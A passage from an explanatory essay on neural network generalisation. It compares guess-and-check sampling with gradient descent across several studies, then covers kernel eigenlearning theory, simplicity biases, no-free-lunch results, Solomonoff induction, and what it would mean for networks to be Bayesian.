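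Two classifiers that tend to misclassify the same five images of digits would therefore produce most functions with similar probabilities. Networks and Gaussian processes might tend to misclassify the same images because they share a prior, or because the digits are badly written. Repeating the comparison with a random forest or nearest-neighbour rule would help distinguish the two explanations.

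### Two experiments with guess-and-check

Sampling the parameters of an actual network avoids the Gaussian process approximation, but it becomes impractical as the training set grows. A random labelling matches 32 two-class labels about once in 4 billion attempts, and 30 ten-class labels once in 10³⁰. Randomly sampled networks often match the labels more frequently than this because of their bias, but researchers have still had to use very small training sets.

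In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well fill much more of parameter space than solutions that don't. They tested small convolutional networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples. The networks had more than 10,000 parameters and could fit the training set while misclassifying all 10,000 test examples. But guess-and-check, which samples parameters at random until the network fits the training set, generalised about as well as SGD, and wider networks did better.

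This result holds only for networks with similar training losses. Chiang and colleagues say that without that restriction SGD performs much better, because most guess-and-check solutions have a higher loss. They also tried two gradient-free searches on larger training sets and found similar generalisation, but they note that these do not directly test the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and reached different conclusions. They used 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks each from guess-and-check and SGD. Guess-and-check had a mean test accuracy of 82.8 per cent. SGD reached 83.6 per cent when the initial weights were drawn from the distribution that Chiang and colleagues had used, but 96.3 per cent when they were drawn from a standard one.

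The difference comes from the size of the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. The cross-entropy loss is then close to zero as soon as the predicted labels are correct. If the correct class leads by 1, the gradient is still 27 per cent of its maximum, but if it leads by 20, the gradient is about two billionths of its maximum. SGD therefore almost stops before it can increase the margin. Standard initialisation makes the weights smaller in wider layers, so training continues. Guess-and-check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases does not change its classifications.

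The disagreement over width also arises from how the losses were normalised. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the data lowers its loss without changing its classifications, so a fair comparison of losses requires normalisation. Chiang and colleagues divided by the overall size of each layer's weights, which can grow with width even when the most the layer can stretch an input does not. For example, a layer that copies k inputs to k outputs has an overall weight size of √k, although it never stretches its input. Peleg and Hein instead estimated how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes.

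At a fixed loss, guess-and-check improved with width under Chiang and colleagues' normalisation but got worse under the one Peleg and Hein preferred. Peleg and Hein therefore based their conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. Extra width raised this accuracy for SGD but barely changed it for guess-and-check. It also barely changed the probability that a random draw fits the data. SGD found larger margins in wider networks, as the example of the classifier in the plane would suggest.

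When Peleg and Hein started SGD from solutions that guess-and-check had found, it improved nearly all of them, even though they already fitted the data. SGD therefore does more than fit the data faster. Adding layers, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check and either lowered or did not improve that of SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

### What changes with more training data

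Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples in these comparisons, while Mingard and colleagues usually used 10,000. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied the range between, with 30 to 600 examples from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so volume became the number of weight settings.

Randomly chosen weights would almost never get all 600 labels right, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics for counting rare states. It moves through parameter space by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps an estimate of how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability equal to the old combination's estimated count divided by the new one's, or always if that ratio exceeds 1. Each visit raises the estimate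 for the current combination, which steers the walk towards rarer ones. When all combinations receive about the same number of visits, the estimates are close to proportional to the true counts.

Among the settings with no training errors, the number of settings falls steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so guess-and-check would almost always land near it. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent on the full training set, for the smallest of three networks, with about 76,000 weights.

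| Dataset | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Errors of random sampling relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 times |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 times |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 times |

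The accuracy gap shrinks from about 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST and 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when there are few data, and that the architecture becomes more important as data accumulate. This would reconcile the earlier studies and fit work by Yang and colleagues (2026). Pakman and colleagues report that this work used larger training sets and found that the most common solutions often generalised as well as those from highly tuned SGD.

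The trend is less clear in the last column. On MNIST, gradient descent's relative advantage was larger with 600 examples than with 30 in all three networks, while on Fashion-MNIST it was smaller in all three. In the example of the classifier in the plane, more data would narrow the range of possible directions and bring the two error rates closer, but random sampling would still make a third more errors. A shrinking gap in accuracy may therefore show only that the task has become easier for both methods.

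Batch noise does not explain the advantage in these experiments, because gradient descent on the full training set was more accurate on average than training on small batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The effect of width differed from that in Peleg and Hein's study. With random sampling, the wider network was slightly more accurate than the smallest one in five of six cases.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes a related argument that adding data changes which solutions have the largest volume. Parameters that fit a large dataset also fit any smaller part of it, so good solutions exist even when the dataset is small. But they may occupy only a small, sharp region, and training finds a larger one that generalises less well. Adding data rules out many of these worse solutions.

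*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason for guess-and-check to improve with more examples. It shows that the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of p, the probability that a random draw computes the true function. If p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the logarithmic term only doubles. The result guarantees that guess-and-check generalises given enough examples, but not that it generalises as well as gradient descent from the same number of examples.

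### Width and depth in a simpler model

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that random sampling can fail completely where gradient descent succeeds. The setting is matrix factorisation, in which a learner must recover a table of numbers from a few measurements. The true table has low rank, which means that its rows are combinations of a few patterns. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the rows are (1, 2) and (3, ?), the missing number must be 6.

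The learner represents the table as a product of d weight matrices, which may have a nonlinear function between them. The inner dimension k corresponds to a network's width and d to its depth. Alexander and colleagues proved that if there is no nonlinear function, or if it is antisymmetric like tanh, the entries of a random table become independent Gaussian numbers as the width grows. Knowing the entries 1, 2 and 3 then gives no information about the missing number, so in this limit guess-and-check is no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. For Gaussian weights and a fixed tolerance on the training error, the difference between the two methods' success probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

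Alexander and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent from small initial weights avoids this failure for two matrices with no nonlinear function between them. If the measurements preserve the sizes of low-rank tables well enough, gradient descent closely recovers the true table at any width, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together, the two results give a case in which gradient descent provably generalises better than guess-and-check.

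The failure can be explained by the kernel. Each column of the table is the network's output for a different input, and these inputs are all at right angles to one another. An antisymmetric activation function keeps the correlation between such inputs at zero in every layer, so the NNGP cannot learn about one column from another. Real images are not all at right angles, and ReLU isn't antisymmetric, so the failure doesn't imply that wide image classifiers would fall to chance.

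Depth has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep factorisation has the right prior for a rank-one table. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the depth d grows, the probability that guess-and-check fails to generalise falls at least as fast as 1/d. This holds if there are no nonlinear functions, the weights are rescaled to keep their product at a fixed size, and the measurements meet a similar condition. In their experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict.

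Depth hurt guess-and-check on images in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but it helped in this model because the target had rank one. Depth also helped in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), which measured volumes for a network that had to separate points on spirals. The effect of width or depth on random sampling therefore depends on whether it makes the prior better suited to the task.

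### How long a network remembers its initial weights

If the bias of a random network explains how a trained one behaves, some of that bias must survive training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues tested one aspect of this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). They multiplied the initial weights of residual networks by different constants, trained the networks on CIFAR-10, and measured how much the final test accuracy depended on the constant.

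With plain SGD, a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, a nine-layer network fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training labels at every scale of initial weights, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent with the smallest weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. Other training methods reduced it, as the table shows.

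| Training method, batch size 128 | Spread in test accuracy across initial scales |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 points |
| SGD, ten times the learning rate | 23.8 points |
| SGD, ten times the learning rate, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Standard tuned SGD, with momentum, weight decay and augmentation | 0.0 points |

The tuned method also reached the highest accuracy, 94.2 per cent. Das and colleagues attribute the differences to the total regularisation accumulated during training. Each step with a weight penalty λ and learning rate η shrinks the weights by a fraction of about λη. If λ is 0.01, the learning rate averages 0.005 and training lasts 100,000 steps, these fractions add up to 5. The contribution of the initial weights then shrinks to e⁻⁵, or less than 1 per cent, of its original size. For plain SGD, the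 corresponding sum grows with the square of the learning rate and falls with the batch size, which would explain why a low learning rate preserves the initial scale for so long.

These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses to a standard size. Multiplying all the initial weights by a constant should therefore barely change how a random network classifies inputs, so the prior over functions should be almost the same at every scale. But the scale does affect training. In a normalised layer, weights that are 25 times larger move about 625 times less per step relative to their size. The loss of up to 26 points is thus hard to attribute to a different prior, and may instead reflect how little the hidden layers changed.

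A perfect random sampler's results would not depend on its starting point, so a training method whose results don't depend on the initial scale can still keep the architecture's bias. But a procedure whose results depend this strongly on the initial scale cannot be sampling from a single posterior, so the match between P_SGD and P_B must depend on the training method.

### How much the architecture and the optimiser contribute

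One way to compare the contributions is to calculate the share of gradient descent's improvement over chance that random sampling also achieves. For Peleg and Hein's networks with 16 examples and a standard initialisation, this share is 71 per cent. Across the networks and datasets that Pakman and colleagues tested, it is 38 to 51 per cent with 30 examples, 77 to 88 per cent with 300, and 83 to 91 per cent with 600. In the main experiment by Mingard and colleagues, with 10,000 examples, it is about 100 per cent, although they used a Gaussian process in place of random sampling.

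The optimiser appears more important when measured by the number of errors. Random sampling made more than four times as many errors as SGD with a good initialisation in Peleg and Hein's test, and between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many as gradient descent in the tests by Pakman and colleagues. The architecture therefore accounts for most of these networks' improvement over chance once they have a few hundred examples, but the optimiser still considerably affects how many errors remain. With only a few dozen examples and ten classes, the optimiser accounts for about half of the improvement over chance.

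These measurements come from small networks and easy datasets. Guess-and-check has been used with at most about 32 training images. The Wang–Landau estimates by Pakman and colleagues go up to 600 images, but only for networks with binary weights. The evidence on random sampling for the full CIFAR-10 training set is indirect. It comes from Gaussian processes, which are less accurate than convolutional networks by several percentage points or more. No comparable measurement exists for large language models.

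## What kind of simplicity is shared, and why it suits real data

If the architecture supplies most of a network's advantage over chance, we need to know which functions it favours. The Oxford group and Wilson both say it favours simple ones, and both connect simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. But networks are bad at some functions that very short programs compute. Even an accurate description of the bias would not explain why the favoured functions suit photographs and handwriting.

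### Smooth functions or short programs

In the online discussion of the Oxford group's work, John Wentworth argued that the relevant simplicity is closer to smoothness, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. A bias towards smooth functions makes a method good at interpolation (filling in values between known examples), but not necessarily at other kinds of prediction. For example, a smooth curve through the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 gives a good value halfway between the second and third terms, but predicting the hundredth term requires the rule that the nth term is n squared.

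Wentworth compared smoothness to ZIP compression. Any file that ZIP shrinks a lot has low Kolmogorov complexity, but the reverse is false. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but ZIP can hardly compress them. Similarly, smooth functions tend to have short descriptions, but many short programs compute functions that are far from smooth.

Skalse thought that Kolmogorov complexity was still relevant, but agreed that networks do not favour every function with a short program. His counterexample, the identity function, is also a problem for Wentworth's account, because copying the input to the output is about as smooth as a function can be. Another participant suggested that a feed-forward network may not favour functions whose short programs repeat one procedure many times, since the network performs only a fixed number of steps. This suggests that the size of the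 smallest circuit is a better measure than the length of the shortest program. But fully connected networks have difficulty learning parity, even though a circuit of 30 two-input gates can compute it for 31 inputs, so they do not favour every function with a small circuit either.

The Oxford group wrote a function's outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and measured how well the string compresses. A commenter, nostalgebraist, objected to this measure, which ignores the distances between inputs. Suppose one function of the whole numbers from 0 to 7 has outputs 00001111 and another has outputs 01010101. Both strings are very regular. If a network receives the number as a single real-valued input, we would expect it to favour the first function, whose output changes once, over the second, whose output changes seven times. If it receives the number as three binary digits, the first function copies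 the first digit and the second copies the last. A fully connected network with random weights treats all the digits alike, so the two functions are then exactly equally probable. The strings are the same under both encodings, so their compressibility cannot explain the difference.

Skalse replied that most complexity measures roughly agree on which objects are complex, so a result that holds for several computable measures probably holds for the ideal one as well. He added that sampling can estimate probabilities only if the set of functions is finite. nostalgebraist answered that different measures may well agree about the same objects, but that turning real-valued inputs into bits changes the objects. The agreement therefore has to survive the translation into bits, and nobody had said what makes such a translation good enough. The example above suggests that nostalgebraist is right. The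 objection barely affects the group's experiments on seven binary inputs, where the networks did receive bits. It matters more when the conclusion is applied to images, where generalisation depends heavily on distances between inputs.

### What language models favour

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for a bias towards short programs in a different kind of network in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to sequences of whole numbers. Each sequence came from a formula that combines the position i and the number 2 by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version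 of the model gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also generated sequences from GPT-2 models with random weights, drawing new weights for each sequence. Each sequence had ten binary digits, and its complexity was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Ten fair coin tosses give a sequence of complexity 1 with probability 1/512. The untrained models produced low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained GPT-2 models showed an even stronger preference for low complexity.

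This is good evidence that the bias is not limited to image classifiers or seven-bit inputs. It is weaker evidence for a bias towards short programs in general, because repetition is a very limited kind of program and the formulas contain no loops. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

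Newer results suggest that the relevant kind of simplicity is small circuit size. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite work by Arthur Jacot in which a particular norm of a residual network's parameters is closely related, under certain assumptions, to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. They add that nobody yet knows whether practical training makes this norm small.

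Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a bias built for one kind of data helps with another. They converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks into pictures, one per row with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures are unrelated, yet the networks generalised well, and a compression bound came close to explaining their test error. However, Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a finding by Damien Teney and colleagues that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. The two findings are compatible, since a bias can lead to results much better than chance without being the best one for the task.

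### Computing which functions a kernel learns

For a Gaussian process we do not have to choose a measure of simplicity, because the kernel and the distribution of inputs determine which functions it learns easily. One can write any kernel as a sum

k(x, x') = Σ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x')

where the functions φᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions and the numbers λᵢ, none of them negative, are its eigenvalues. The eigenfunctions are orthonormal, which means that the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the inputs is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. A random draw from the Gaussian process is a sum of the eigenfunctions with independent random coefficients, and λᵢ is the variance of the coefficient of φᵢ. A large eigenvalue therefore means that the prior expects a lot of that eigenfunction.

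The form of the eigenfunctions depends on the inputs. If the inputs lie evenly on a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are waves. Low-frequency waves usually have the largest eigenvalues, in which case the bias is towards smoothness in the ordinary sense. If the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s and the kernel comes from a fully connected network, the eigenfunctions are the parities of subsets of the string's entries. For photographs, one has to compute the eigenfunctions numerically.

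Peter Sollich derived a formula in 2001 for the expected test error in terms of the eigenvalues and the target function. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan later connected it to wide neural networks. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a simpler derivation. Write the target as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients vᵢ. Averaged over random training sets, the prediction contains each eigenfunction with coefficient Lᵢvᵢ, where

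Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

Lᵢ is the fraction of the i-th eigenfunction that the method has learned. The number κ is the same for all eigenfunctions and falls as the training set grows. Without a noise term in the kernel formula, κ is whatever value makes the fractions add up to n, the number of training examples.

When κ = 0.1, the fraction learned is 0.91 for an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, 0.50 for one with eigenvalue 0.1, and 0.09 for one with eigenvalue 0.01. Suppose the kernel has one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. The fractions then add up to 0.91 + 10 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.09, or about 15, so κ falls to 0.1 after about 15 examples. It falls to 0.01 after about 60.

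When the labels contain no noise, the expected squared error on new inputs is

E₀ Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ², where E₀ = n / (n − Σ Lᵢ²)

The sum measures how much of the target remains unlearned. The factor E₀ is always above 1 and accounts for the variation between training sets. The table shows the formula's results for targets that consist of a single eigenfunction. Predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of 1.

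| Eigenvalue of the target | Fraction learned, 15 examples | Test error, 15 examples | Fraction learned, 60 examples | Test error, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

With the same kernel and the same amount of data, the error on one target is a hundred times the error on another. For the target with the smallest eigenvalue, the error is higher with 15 examples than with none, because the fit assigns most of the pattern to eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues. Simon and colleagues show that, at small n, this happens to every eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is below a certain threshold. The factor E₀ also explains the peak in double descent. It rises from 1.4 at 15 examples to 2.3 at 60, and grows without limit as n approaches 111, the total number of eigenfunctions in the example.

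The derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones that have the same statistics. This step is not rigorous, so Simon and colleagues checked the formulas against kernel regression and against trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 ReLU units. They used points on a circle, binary strings, points on a sphere, and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formulas agreed well with the results in all of these experiments, and in one they still did so for networks as narrow as 20 units.

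The theory can also explain Skalse's example of the identity function. Suppose a kernel has to learn to copy the last of seven bits, coded as ±1, and the training set consists of all the odd numbers, so the last bit is always +1. "Copy the last bit" and "always answer +1" then fit the training data equally well. The exact fit with the smallest norm is a weighted sum of the two functions, with weights proportional to their eigenvalues. For the NNGP of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, the eigenvalue is about 0.34 for the constant function and about 0.07 for each single bit. The constant therefore gets a weight of 0.83 and the copying function 0.17. For an even number, the prediction is 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, which is positive and therefore wrong. We can predict this error from the eigenvalues but not from smoothness or program length, because both functions are smooth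 and have very short programs.

### No kernel suits every target

Simon and colleagues proved that no kernel can favour every function at once. Suppose each function in a complete orthonormal set serves in turn as the target, and we measure the overlap between the target and the prediction. Without a noise term, the overlaps add up to exactly n, the number of examples, whatever the kernel. This is because n examples give a kernel only n functions to combine, as in the earlier calculation for the parity of four inputs out of thirty. Unlike the formula for the test error, this result is exact. Raising one eigenvalue therefore helps the method learn that eigenfunction but makes it learn the others less well.

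Simon and colleagues' law implies that any rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 314 million examples to halve its squared error on the parity of 31 inputs.

David Wolpert's classic no-free-lunch theorem covers all learning methods, not just kernels. Each method does no better than chance on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged over every possible labelling of the inputs. Simon and colleagues note that this result has little practical significance, because the set of all labellings is vast and almost entirely noise. Their own law needs an average over only one complete set of orthogonal functions.

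Ordinary kernels favour simple functions, but they succeed because their eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues match the target well. Suppose we assign a fixed random sign g(x), either +1 or −1, to every input x, and replace the kernel k(x, x') with g(x) k(x, x') g(x'). The new kernel has the same eigenvalues as the old one, and each of its eigenfunctions is an old eigenfunction multiplied by g. If the old kernel could learn to tell cats from dogs, the new one will fail at that task, but it will learn equally fast a scrambled version in which each label is multiplied by g(x). The same formula gives the test error for both kernels, and it includes no measure of simplicity.

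A very wide network and its matching Gaussian process have the same eigenfunctions, and for image labels much of the target lies in those with large eigenvalues, as Göring and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. This account of what the two share also covers their failures on parity and XNOR. It does not cover targets such as the staircase function, which become easy only for the network, and only once training has changed its kernel.

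### Whether anything justifies the preference

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real targets match these kernels because real data have low complexity. They show that trained networks can compress the labels of many datasets far below the size of random labels. They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem in which learning is impossible because the labels are incompressible. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier with a short description can fit them much better than guessing. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, guessing gives a cross-entropy of 2.30 nats, and a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe cannot get below about 2.16, leaving aside a small constant. Real labels clearly can be compressed, but this is an observation about the datasets we have, and it doesn't yet explain why a preference for simple functions is a good policy.

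Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the new accounts of generalisation have a gap here because they lack a theorem about individual functions. The classical guarantee for classes of low capacity holds whether or not the world is simple, but the user has to choose a class that contains a good function. In the newer accounts, an individual function counts as simple if it has a low norm, is smooth or has a short program. Whether it counts as simple therefore depends on the language used to describe it, since changing the language can make a long description short. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling such functions simple makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

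Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that compression bounds don't supply the missing theorem, because the bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which still has to be assumed.

An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows that a class's capacity has little to do with how simple its individual functions are. Suppose we work modulo 19, observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). The function f(x) = x fits and predicts 0. The function f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits but predicts 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines ax + b, which has 19² = 361 members, and the second belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. A bound based on class size is therefore the same for both. More generally, if we use the same trick as scrambling the kernel and flip the outputs of every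 classifier in a class wherever any fixed function equals 1, the VC dimension of the class does not change.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to close the gap, and endorse none of them:

- The world itself may be simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen, for instance, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler laws are more likely to be true. The trouble is that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but what we want is an explanation of that success, and a claim this general doesn't provide much of one.
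- The data may be simple because people made them so, by deciding what to photograph, how to measure it and which categories to use. This is plausible for a curated set such as CIFAR-10. It is less so for text from the internet, which developers mostly just collect.
- Particular kinds of data may have particular structure. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have distinctive statistics, including power-law scaling and correlations among many pixels at once, which deep networks are well suited to exploit.

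Sterkenburg and colleagues call the last of these something of a retreat, because it replaces a general principle with a separate investigation for each domain. But I see no reason to regret that if the aim is to explain why networks and Gaussian processes do well on images. The eigenvalue theory already works this way. One can measure how much of a dataset's target lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and predict the error, without deciding whether the world is simple.

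### An answer from universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues want a more general answer, and they begin by ruling out the argument that we should prefer simplicity because it has worked before. Even if we have solved many problems and all the answers were simple, the next answer is one more unseen item in a list, and by the same counting as before, every possible answer is consistent with the list so far. Evolution does not justify the preference either. If the first creatures computed functions chosen uniformly at random, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

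Their own answer gives up on showing that simple functions predict well. They show instead that a certain predictor does almost as well as any rival we could actually build. This is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture of all possible programs, with more weight on shorter ones. The core of the argument takes only a few lines:

1. Each program i gives the observed sequence x a probability νᵢ(x). The mixture gives it ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x), where wᵢ is the prior weight of program i.
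2. All the terms are non-negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every program i.
3. Take the loss to be the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability given to what happened. The mixture's total loss then exceeds that of program i by at most log(1/wᵢ).

If a program has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than the program's, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, that is at most 0.0001 bits per prediction. This bound holds wherever the sequence comes from.

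The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the mixture access to all the information its user already has, including every known programming language. The relevant measure is then how accessible a predictor is, not how simple it is in an absolute sense. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long, but a short command will fetch it on a computer connected to the internet. They prove that, apart from a small constant, a rival can beat the mixture only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the user did not already have. They also prove that no short program, even a randomised one, can be expected to produce such information, so a rival that does much better would need to have been given some of it.

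The result has serious limits, which Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the bound holds only for the logarithmic loss. The guarantee fails if we count mistakes instead, because a contrived sequence can make the method get every bit wrong, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would get at least half of them right.

### Whether this closes the gap

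The theorem concerns a mixture of all programs, not an individual function, and it does not imply that a short program fitting the data will predict better than a long one. Taken literally, then, it is not what Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. But it supports a general rule without assuming that the world is simple, which is the feature they admire in the classical theory. It is a better candidate for a general principle than the claim that the world or the data are simple, and it answers the complaint about language because it makes the preference for simplicity relative to what one knows.

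However, the bound does not fully explain success, as Sterkenburg and colleagues' argument shows. It would still hold if image labels were random, but the mixture and every accessible rival would then predict badly. To explain why anything predicts image labels well, we have to add that some accessible predictor does, which is a fact about images. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that one cannot be sure the mixture will predict accurately. They fairly object to Goldblum and colleagues that "low complexity" needs an answer to "relative to what, and why?". Their theorem answers that question for an ideal predictor and for its users' policy, but not for the datasets on which networks have succeeded.

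The methods we are trying to explain also fall far short of the ideal predictor. Specifying which four of thirty inputs a parity depends on takes about 15 bits. If a program for parity is, say, 100 bits long, Solomonoff induction would lose at most about 115 bits in total before predicting almost perfectly. A rotation-invariant kernel needs more than 24,000 examples to learn the same function. The preference for simplicity that fully connected networks and their Gaussian processes share at the start of training therefore doesn't extend to all short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues offer universal induction as a baseline for measuring such deviations, and they think that language models that reason step by step come closer to it. They may well be right, but a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does not become more universal by reasoning for longer, so the two methods would differ in this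 respect.

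## Is the shared success evidence that networks are Bayesian?

People use the word "Bayesian" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Gaussian process regression applies Bayes' rule exactly, and trained networks resemble Gaussian processes in several ways, so one might conclude that networks also succeed because they are Bayesian. Mingard called his popular account of the Oxford experiments *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*.

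### Four claims under one name

The earlier example of three inputs in a row shows the difference. When the two outer labels are 0, the posterior gives the function 000 a probability of 16/17, or 94 per cent, and 010 the remaining 6 per cent.

The sampling claim is that training from random starts ends at functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If so, about 94 networks in 100 would compute 000 and six would compute 010, though each network would still give one definite answer for the middle input.

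The averaging claim is about predictions. A method that satisfies it averages the predictions of all the functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and assigns a probability of 94 per cent to the output 0 for the middle input.

The uncertainty claim is that the method's probabilities, such as that 94 per cent, match how often its predictions are right. Suppose we draw many true functions from the prior and apply the method to each. If the claim is true, 94 per cent of the predictions it makes with 94 per cent confidence will be right.

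The much weaker descriptive claim is only that Bayesian quantities such as the marginal likelihood help us analyse a learning method, whatever the method itself computes.

A method can satisfy the sampling claim without the averaging claim, but it is then less accurate. If the true function is a draw from the posterior, the best guess for the middle label is wrong 1 time in 17, or 6 per cent. A network that is also drawn at random from the posterior is wrong whenever it differs from the true function, which happens with probability 2 × 16/17 × 1/17, or 11 per cent.

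Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues make the sampling claim only as a first-order approximation. The popular account says networks behave "like Bayesian learning agents", which suggests a stronger claim, but its evidence is the same comparison of P_SGD with P_B.

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) treats averaging over parameter settings as the defining property of a Bayesian method, rather than the use of a prior or Bayes' rule. Training one network with a penalty on large weights amounts to searching for the peak of a posterior, which involves both a prior and Bayes' rule. Wilson still calls this "not at all Bayesian" because it relies on a single setting of the parameters. By this criterion, a single trained network is not Bayesian, even if SGD samples the posterior perfectly.

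A deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained from different random starts, comes closer to the posterior average, and Wilson regards it as a rough approximation. He notes that a single network is typically overconfident, giving its predicted class a much higher probability than its accuracy justifies, so ordinary training does not satisfy the uncertainty claim either. His later use of PAC-Bayes bounds needs only the descriptive claim, since those bounds hold regardless of how training found the function.

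### A Gaussian process without probabilities

The shared success would support the stronger claims only if Gaussian processes predicted well because they are Bayesian. But we can derive their predictions without assigning a probability to any function. Suppose we simply want a function that fits the data reasonably well without being too large or wiggly, and choose f to minimise

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

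where ‖f‖ is the norm that belongs to the kernel. The solution is a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), because any part of f at right angles to these would increase the norm without changing f at the training inputs. The outputs at the training inputs are then Kα and the squared norm is αᵀKα, so we have to minimise

|Kα − y|² + λ αᵀKα

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y. With c again standing for the kernel values between the new input z and the training inputs, the prediction is

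f(z) = cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

This method is called kernel ridge regression, and its prediction equals the Gaussian process mean, with λ in place of the noise variance σ². As λ shrinks to zero, the prediction approaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. In the earlier example, with outputs of 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, the weights α are 1.16 and −1.16. The prediction at 0.5 is 0.645, as we found by conditioning.

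Even the posterior variance has a meaning that doesn't involve probability. If a function f has norm at most B and passes through all the training points, its value at z differs from that of the smallest-norm fit by at most B times the posterior standard deviation at z. This is because the difference is the inner product of f with a fixed combination of kernel functions, and the norm of that combination is the posterior standard deviation. In the example, if the true function has norm at most 2, its value at 0.5 is within about 0.84 of the prediction.

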